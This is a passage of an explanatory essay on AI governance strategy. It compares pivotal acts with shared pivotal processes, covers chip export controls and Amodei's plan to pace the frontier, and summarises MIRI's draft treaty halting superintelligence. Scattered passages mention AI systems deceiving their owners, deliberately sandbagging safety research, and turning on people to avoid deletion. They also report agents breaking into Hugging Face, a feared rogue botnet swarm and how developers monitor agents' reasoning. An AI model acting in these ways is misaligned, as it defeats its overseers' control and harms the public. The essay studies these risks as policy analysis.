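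Critch first described the alternative as "legitimate" global regulation. A reader objected that the word could refer to several different complaints. Calling a medical test illegitimate, for example, could mean that it doesn't work, that it has side effects or that a regulator hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and referred instead to regulatory efforts from "a broader base of consensual actors". So his principle depends more on consent than on official status.

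He still supports shutting AI projects down in emergencies, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely. He thinks humanity should develop tools for this that can destroy hardware quickly over a wide area, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics. These would do less collateral damage than explosives. He objects only to AGI developers planning to build them. An AGI that recommends or carries out an attack on the world's hardware might be deceiving its owners, and a company that plans such an attack creates all the problems described above.

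This gives the power to someone other than the AGI developers, but it doesn't settle when they may use it. The irresponsible nation in Critch's example presumably wouldn't consent. If a single government owned the tools and fired them at that nation's data centres, the act would be unilateral in the strict sense, even though no AI company took part.

### An immune system built in parts

Critch's June post gives the example of an "AI immune system" that many actors could build together. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure, and a distributed network of pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each contributed a part, for example by designing the emitters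 or installing them in their own jurisdictions.

Critch thinks the shared route is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also considers it more practical because its participants don't have to alarm everyone else by trying to transform the world alone. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, and he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough.

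Yudkowsky did not want to assume that, and in a reply below the post he asked how secure "way more secure" is, how the operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He suggested that the proposal implied a global dictatorship, perhaps with drones to kill political leaders who opposed it. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are, and that nobody can show a vague proposal to be less scary until somebody makes it more specific.

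Two other readers then discussed whether anyone could build the monitor. One, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, sketched a design. Many computers would inspect internet traffic. Each could report to a central machine only by filling in a fixed form, sent through a simple device that accepts nothing else. The central machine would have no connection to the wider network. Each inspecting computer would also send a steady signal, so that a loss of signal would reveal a crash. People would review every alert before the system acted. A hacker who took over an inspecting computer could send false alerts or suppress real ones, but would find it hard to break into the rest of the system.

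Detection remains a problem because neither of them could say what evidence of a rogue AI would look like. The other reader thought there were four possibilities, all bad. A crude detector would shut down practically every computer if its threshold were low, and miss the rogue AI if its threshold were high. A precise detector that nobody updates would have to be right from the start about AIs that didn't exist when it was built. If people do update it, attackers can get in through the updates or the people who write them. The engineer also suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would be a kind of missile, and asked whether the system would fire one into China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there.

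So the immune system isn't a mild alternative to burning GPUs, because it would need intrusive surveillance and might need force against countries that stayed out. But Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that a single company should do the job. A world monitor run by one company is at least as frightening as one run by several governments. Sharing the work also matters for consent, because each government could police its own territory under its own laws, and only the states that stayed out would face coercion from abroad.

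### Whether institutions would act in time

The most damaging reply to Critch's case is political. One commenter compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world has not banned this research, even though people know what plagues look like, scientists have demonstrated the danger, and nobody has a giant economic incentive to continue. AI is harder to regulate on each of these counts. Yudkowsky made the same comparison and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler.

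Another commenter wrote that leaving the job to the UN doesn't help people who can't make the UN care, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." He denied that advocates of pivotal acts had committed a fallacy. He thought they had considered the institutional route and were much more pessimistic about it than Critch was.

A year later, the commenter who had raised gain-of-function research partly backed down. He wrote that governments had moved at least marginally closer to stopping AI development, though he still didn't expect a ban. Since then, Critch's prediction that alarming abilities would appear before AGI has proved fairly accurate. In 2026 OpenAI let outside investigators study how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence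 becomes relative to people. But a developer's proposal is far from rules that could stop a determined rival. Critch's argument depends on outsiders being willing and able to impose such rules, and so far there is little evidence that they are.

His logical point therefore holds, because the premises don't imply that the first AGI's owner has to act. His practical claim that the shared route is easier remains unproven, as does the opposite claim. The gain-of-function commenter thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react, but he didn't say how he reached this estimate. Another participant doubted it because a team that burned the world's GPUs would make an enemy of every government and need an AI able to defeat all their armed forces.

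Another commenter treats the choice as a matter of degree. Unlimited technical or political ability would be enough on its own, but real plans need both, and having less of one means needing more of the other. On this view, a company that wins over some governments can make do with a weaker AI, which would be easier to align and test. Critch liked the comment and said he had considered writing about the trade-off between maximising good outcomes alone and preserving norms of consent.

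#### What an aligned AGI would advise

Another reply is that the owners' intentions don't matter, because a company with an aligned AGI can ask it whether a unilateral act or a shared process is better. The AGI will then persuade the owners to take the better route, even if they had planned to take the other. Rivals can foresee this, so the company's declared plans shouldn't affect how hard they race.

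Critch's argument mostly holds despite this reply. The problems he describes arise in the years before anyone has an aligned AGI to consult, while the company is hiring staff and other institutions are deciding whether to trust it. As another reader pointed out, a pivotal process might also finish before then, perhaps by ensuring that nobody builds an autonomous AGI until alignment is solved. And the owners can rely on the AGI's advice only if they have already aligned it. But the reply does create one difficulty for Critch, because a company can't reassure its rivals much by promising to hold back if they believe that any owner of an aligned AGI will end up following its advice.

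#### Whether to keep both options open

One defender of pivotal acts welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous. He argued that if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, discouraging people from thinking about it leaves everyone less prepared. He also worried that extra steps and participants would slow the most careful projects just when a careless one might overtake them. He compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but led to much more harm overall.

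He thought that if the future is saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process is what saves it. His opponent gave roughly the same odds for planned pivotal acts. The opponent attributed their disagreement partly to different views of how likely catastrophe is by default, and partly to the fact that he expected many small shifts where others expected sharp turns. Institutions have many chances to respond to warnings if AI improves gradually, but they may have none if it jumps from harmless to overwhelming.

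### A developer that steps aside

A company could also try to calm the race by promising to drop out of it. OpenAI's charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, promises that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company would work out the details case by case, but it gives a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years as a typical trigger.

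The promise apparently still stands, though OpenAI's more recent statements of principle give it little support. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, lists the commitment in its *November update* as having survived along with the rest of the charter. But OpenAI published new principles in 2026 that, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, don't mention stepping aside and imply that the company will put competitiveness first if it has to. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) names five core principles as its guide. In November it argued that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

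Relying on the clause would be unwise. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and every developer has a motive to believe its own project is the safest. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, only one competitor would leave the race. A careless third project could carry on, and a pivotal act would still have to stop it.

### Defence without stopping anyone

Critch and Yudkowsky both assume that if unsafe projects continue, one of them will eventually kill everyone. A commenter on Critch's April post questioned this. If the first AGI is safe, its owners could use it to make humanity more resilient while other projects continued, for example by developing vaccines against new viruses, shutting down any AI that tried to harm many people, and helping rivals to compromise. Shutting down an AI that has attacked people violates far fewer norms than shutting down every project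 in advance. The safe project might also use its commercial and research advantages to extend its lead peacefully. But the commenter later acknowledged that safety takes time and money, so a less cautious project might overtake the safe one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops a related strategy in more detail in *AI for AI safety* (2025). Many people worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Carlsmith wants developers to build a second loop, using each generation of safe AI to make the next one safe to use. The second loop must either keep up with the first or slow it down.

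AI labour could help in many ways, none of which has to save the world by itself. Carlsmith mainly hopes that AI systems will do alignment research. They could also prove that important software is secure, watch for rogue AIs, detect manipulation attempts, and improve disease surveillance and vaccine production. They could forecast the risks of a new model, and help rival developers negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Carlsmith suggests calling the combined result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", and he thinks the search for one decisive act can easily mislead people about what safety requires.

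He doesn't rely on defence alone. He considers restraint in building more capable AI extremely important, and his list of uses for AI includes offensive hacking techniques for shutting down dangerous projects. He doubts that the world will manage a long global pause, so he wants to make the best use of whatever restraint is achievable. He suggests that the best time for restraint may be a "sweet spot" when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet able to disempower humanity. Restraint before then would achieve less because the AI systems couldn't help as much, and restraint afterwards would mean working with systems that could take over.

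Carlsmith isn't sure the sweet spot exists. An AI good enough to help might already be good enough to take over, which is close to Yudkowsky's reason for denying that weak pivotal acts exist. People might also be unable to tell good safety research from bad, or the AIs might deliberately do worse work on safety than on other things. Even if the method works in principle, AI might learn to speed up capabilities research well before it can do much for safety, and developers might not invest enough in safety.

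Carlsmith's basic model compares how capable a developer's AI is with how capable an AI that developer can handle safely. A critic objected that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its own limit. Carlsmith replied that he had simplified the model on purpose and had discussed multiple actors in an earlier essay. Still, a careful developer's safety research helps with a careless rival only if the rival adopts it or the careful developer can defend everyone else against the rival's AI.

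Some of this defensive work has institutional backing. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has made "AI Resilience" one of its three initial priority programmes and says it supports practical technical solutions to reduce AI's risks.

### Whether attack outruns defence

A defence that doesn't stop rivals has to hold against every unsafe AI they build. If each of fifty such AIs had an independent 1% chance of getting past the world's defences, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If each had a 0.1% chance, that chance would be about 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the defences must be extremely reliable unless something else keeps the number of unsafe AIs down.

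Defences are likely to be more reliable against some kinds of attack than others. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* calls it a misconception that there is a single balance between attack and defence. Cheap, verified software might make computers much harder to break into while engineered viruses remained easier to make than to stop, a possibility that worries Barnett and Scher. An AI that wanted to kill people could attack wherever defences were weakest, so strong defences elsewhere would not be enough. The essay also points out that people usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from the results, which would be reckless with a potentially catastrophic AI or biotechnology.

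*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the first AIs to turn on people may do so before they are strong enough to win. An AI that expects its developers to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to none. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about a model that knows its developers will replace it within months. Other AIs might be overconfident, or want something well short of taking over the world. If this is right, early attacks could show people where their defences are weak while mistakes are still survivable.

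The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are some of the most direct evidence so far, and suggest that running a defence matters more than having one. In September, OpenAI's monitoring caught an agent within minutes, but it wasn't running when agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

But in both incidents, a developer was monitoring its own model and could read the model's written reasoning. Hugging Face couldn't, and neither could the target of a rival's AI. If outside models soon match OpenAI's at breaking into computers, as the company expects, the people running them may not monitor them at all. Success in computer security is also weak evidence about defence against biological attacks. The owner of a computer can often install a fix within hours of its release, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people while the disease is already spreading.

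## The case for a state or alliance that keeps the lead

Some people accept that somebody must hold back dangerous AGI projects, but they don't want a single company to do it and don't expect the whole world to agree on it. They would leave the job to one powerful state or an alliance, which would keep its rivals behind and use the time gained to make AI safe.

### From the "entente" to pacing the frontier

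Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's benefits, contains the best-known version of this case. He called it the entente strategy, and the physicist Max Tegmark points out that the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, uses the same name. A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

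Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a similar plan four months earlier in *Situational Awareness*, but he put the government in charge. He expected the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep its secrets from foreign spies. He wanted a lead of a year or two rather than a month or two, partly so that the US would have time to stop for some months to fix an alignment problem. Under his plan, once China could see that it was going to lose, the US would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept rules against the spread of the technology.

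Both plans start by going faster, even though their proponents worry about a race. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that if the US and China are level at every stage, it is rational for both to keep pushing and almost nothing will stop them. This worry about racing was why he supported export controls.

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the leaders to slow down as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how a misaligned swarm behaves, and he feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a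 pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now that they have better models to study, he thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a shared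 "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He doesn't want US companies to slow down alone while Chinese ones are free to keep advancing.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman promised to let in evaluators too.

### How a lead would buy safety

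Put together, these proposals describe a sequence:

1. The alliance denies its rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them, and stops them from smuggling chips or renting them abroad.
2. It protects its models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft. It also tries to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one.
3. Its lead grows. Anthropic argued in 2026 that the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12–24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls.
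4. It spends part of the lead on safety, by developing AI more slowly than it could.
5. It offers its rivals benefits, or limits that bind both sides, in exchange for restraint.

The first four stages aren't a pivotal act, because the rivals can still build an unsafe AGI later. The plan becomes pivotal at the last stage, if the rivals stop building dangerous AI and the restraint lasts.

Whether that act is unilateral depends on why the rivals stop. If China signs because it also fears losing control of AI, the act is fully multilateral. But in the 2024 version, the alliance backs its offer with military superiority, and a government that signs because it would otherwise face a stronger enemy has consented only in a weak sense. If China refuses, the alliance must either tolerate the Chinese projects or stop them by force. Stopping them would be the same act that Yudkowsky assigned to the first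 AGI project, carried out by an alliance.

### Chip export controls in late 2026

The US is already attempting the first stage. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI*, ETV Bharat, 2026) but licenses some others under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026) for 15 January. A chip's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to US customers, which is a fairly generous limit for the chips it covers. Making the chips for China must not divert factory capacity from US buyers, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

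For years Chinese companies could also rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Singapore-based Megaspeed filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies without the chips ever entering China.

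On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones. That is far too few chips to train a leading model, although a company might still rent smaller amounts in many unlinked data centres to run models it already has. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

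Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for US companies that meet reporting requirements. The department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. All five countries bear some of the policy's burden, though none is the rival it is meant to hold back, and the US did not need their consent.

The controls are also less steady than a multi-year plan requires. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted it "to the bitter end". Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Congress is considering bills to make the controls harder to relax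 or evade. The bills would let Congress review licences, have the government track chips, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on chipmaking equipment.

It is hard to say how much export controls have slowed Chinese developers. The top US labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. But export controls aren't the only reason for this gap. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably buy fewer chips than the US labs even without the controls.

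The US lead is also smaller than its chip advantage would suggest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated from past trends that 16 times the computing power should put the US about 13 months ahead of China. The measured gap is about seven months. IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation, which it estimates shortens Chinese labs' lag by about 6.5 months. If so, protecting US models from distillation matters about as much as restricting China's access to chips.

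US companies are trying to do that. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough for coding. A developer who uses a model to write software can see its code and many of its actions, and can test which code works. A competitor can therefore train on the results without seeing the reasoning. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

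### Whether a lead of months is enough to spend

If its rival keeps going at the same speed, an alliance can slow down only by as much as it is ahead. Seven months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei would like. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate, saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts".

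ChinaTalk's answer is that the rival probably wouldn't keep going at the same speed. Chinese labs follow the leaders much as a cyclist rides in another's slipstream. They distil American models, copy methods that others have already proved, and buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of the price a few months after US labs do. If US labs released their models six months later, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. (A delayed release isn't pacing in Amodei's sense, because the labs would go on building stronger models in private.)

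Limiting computing power would reduce the US lead only in part. If sixteen times as much computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months and each doubling is worth the same, halving US labs' computing power would set them back a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could probably regulate its own labs without losing the lead, even if China agreed to nothing.

This reply weakens Sacks's argument considerably, but it depends on rough estimates. IFP based its figure for distillation partly on experiments with one Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, because better evidence is scarce. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Chinese labs would slow down along with American labs only as long as they depend on American models, and the alliance is trying to end that dependence by stopping distillation and theft. If it succeeded, it would have a longer lead,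 which ChinaTalk puts at 13–14 months, still too short to cover two years, but an American slowdown would then hardly affect its rival's pace.

### The answer from Beijing

Amodei said that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to give them room to slow down. China's foreign ministry replied on 14 September 2026 that "narratives of threat … serve only to disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

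Amodei's entente strategy ends with the adversaries giving up the competition. In another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he also wanted democracies to be able to weaken autocracies from within, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to think that restraint would leave China permanently subordinate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the US can't just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the US obtained an overwhelming advantage. China might sabotage the leading projects before the gap became permanent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* warns that an arms race against autocracies makes a world war fought with AI more likely.

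The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the game-theoretic model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to the essay. In one situation in the model, the leader would pause but the laggard would use the pause to race ahead. This situation ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, which taking away its chips doesn't achieve. Talk of total victory makes things worse, because a larger prize for the winner leaves fewer circumstances in which both sides would rationally agree to stop.

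Defenders of the plan can answer that a friendlier tone might not achieve much. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that China's government sees even the idea of a slowdown as an American bid for dominance. The controls also haven't prevented all cooperation, since the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents in September, while the chip ban was in force. But agreeing to a hotline is a much smaller concession for China than limiting its own AI would be. Anthropic claims that a bigger lead would help it engage Chinese experts on safety, which is also more plausible for discussions between researchers than for talks with a government that expects to lose.

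An alliance could keep export controls and drop some of the adversarial rhetoric. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the controls but thinks Amodei's adversarial framing does harm. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. This doesn't require trust, but it gives up the agreement that would make the plan pivotal.

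### Whether the leader would slow down

The alliance also has to use its lead for safety, and American politicians have shown little interest in that. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing regulations into law would mean losing the race to China. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. A government can easily follow the advice to widen its lead and ignore the advice to slow down. In November the US tightened its chip controls, while Amodei was still outlining what a federal law to slow American companies might contain.

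*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives that outline and also describes what Anthropic has done on its own. The company postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also bars each new model that advances the frontier from being used for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

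So at least one leading developer will give up some time, but not much. If every US lab had copied the six-week delay and China had not slowed down, the delay would have used up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Amodei called it "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone first loses ground to its American competitors, and its delay may not slow the alliance as a whole. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. No company can use the national lead to slow down unless its competitors slow down too, by agreement or by law.

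Anthropic says it has begun working with the evaluators who are supposed to verify such an agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that the labs are giving evaluators the full access they promised, because the labs also want to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei still thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they can't. Zvi asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer matters because only the first reason depends on China. If alignment takes five years and the alliance is one year ahead, the alliance can't slow down enough without losing its lead. It will have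 to choose between building an AI it can't trust, letting a rival overtake it, and persuading that rival to stop as well.

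## The case for an international halt or a single joint project

After spending most of its history on the technical problem of making very capable AI safe, MIRI has been trying since 2023 to persuade every country to stop developing AGI. Its goal is still to prevent anyone from building an unaligned superintelligence, but it now wants governments to do this by agreement.

### Why MIRI turned to a treaty

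If nobody can safely use an AI strong enough to stop every rival project, as *AGI Ruin* argues, people have to stop those projects themselves. A company can't close data centres in other countries, but states have police, spies, customs officers and armies, and can sign treaties with each other.

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI says that until recently it had much more hope in using aligned AI to solve the spread of AGI than in a worldwide agreement, which was so obviously difficult to negotiate and enforce. But in December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had conceded that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more impressive than some MIRI staff expected, which suggested that a world-destroying AGI might need few further advances. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Chuck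 Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum in 2023 by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday was.

This made MIRI only slightly less pessimistic. It thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the aim as stopping frontier development for "a very long time", until the world finds a realistic way forward. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

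MIRI researcher Lisa Thiergart disagreed. She expected persuading the leading labs and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years. A reader of the strategy update thought MIRI was giving up on alignment too early. By this reader's count, only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, many with the same background assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem couldn't be solved soon. One defender of the new strategy admitted that the case for government intervention would be much weaker without the premise that alignment will come too late.

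Yudkowsky had already taken the proposal to the public in March 2023, when he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted governments to track every GPU sold and to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary.

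Readers argued about whether this was a call for violence. One compared it to any other treaty with clear terms and firm enforcement, and said such treaties usually make war less likely. Another replied that a country outside the treaty never accepted its terms, so bombing its data centre would mean other countries were imposing their will on it. The second reader is right about consent, although a country outside the treaty would still get a public warning and could avoid the attack by not building the data centre.

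If governments wouldn't agree to a moratorium yet, MIRI's fallback was for them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book's *March to Stop Superintelligence* calls for a treaty banning superintelligence. The Decoder reports that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything less than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The book's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also advises against only keeping a later shutdown possible, because the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer before it is too late.

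### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft of such a treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so governments could sign the treaty without being as pessimistic as the book. They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet and that many of their numbers are guesses.

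#### Who starts it and who decides

The United States and China would start the agreement and run it. The drafters estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the two countries would try to bring in everyone else by offering members access to supervised AI chips.

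The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others later and would act only by consensus. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections, track chips and propose changes to the limits. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions. The body's head could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

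Other members would have little say. They could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but the Council alone would decide on amendments, which would take effect as soon as it agreed. A country could therefore become bound by rules that didn't exist when it joined. The drafters argue that this arrangement reflects who actually has power over AI and keeps the agreement flexible. Most of the world would also be agreeing to let the United States and China govern it, more than to any particular set of limits.

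#### Limits on training, chips and research

The main limits apply to training compute, which the draft counts in FLOP (single arithmetic operations):

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
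| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they chose a level where they don't expect current methods to produce anything dangerous. People could keep using existing models. The Technical Body could also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

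To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a facility declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own that many. Running low-precision arithmetic at half their theoretical speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the banned level.

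Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them and use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The Technical Body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and the Council could cap annual production so that no country could stockpile enough chips to build superintelligence quickly.

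Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods can produce more capable AI with the same computing power. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training AI across many small sites, designing more efficient AI chips and improving chip manufacturing. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research would also be illegal. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

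Restricting research may be the hardest part of the proposal for a free society to accept. The proposal itself calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea". The closest precedent it cites is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. It notes that US courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The proposal treats enforcement as feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a ban on publishing would affect far more people, since about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences.

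The draft says that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people used existing models. But by September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI was helping to build its own successors. If he is right, a treaty signed now would also have to stop people from using existing models for banned research, and according to the draft, that would probably require much more invasive monitoring.

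#### Suspects, outsiders and leavers

If a member suspected another of cheating, it could request a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the draft doesn't exclude the accused country from the vote. China could therefore block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the US could block one of an American site. The drafters expect each power to watch the other mainly with its own intelligence services.

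Countries that stayed out would get almost no AI chips from members. If one of them still seemed to be working on superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, keep harm to civilians as low as practical, and annex no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

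A single member could attack without asking the Council first. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the US or China could presumably block a finding against itself. This multilateral treaty would therefore authorise unilateral attacks, at least by its two strongest members. The drafters spelled this out because they thought a clear threat would deter better and written conditions would make abuse harder.

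A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machinery, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. The drafters point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They suggest that the US and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, but left this out of the text.

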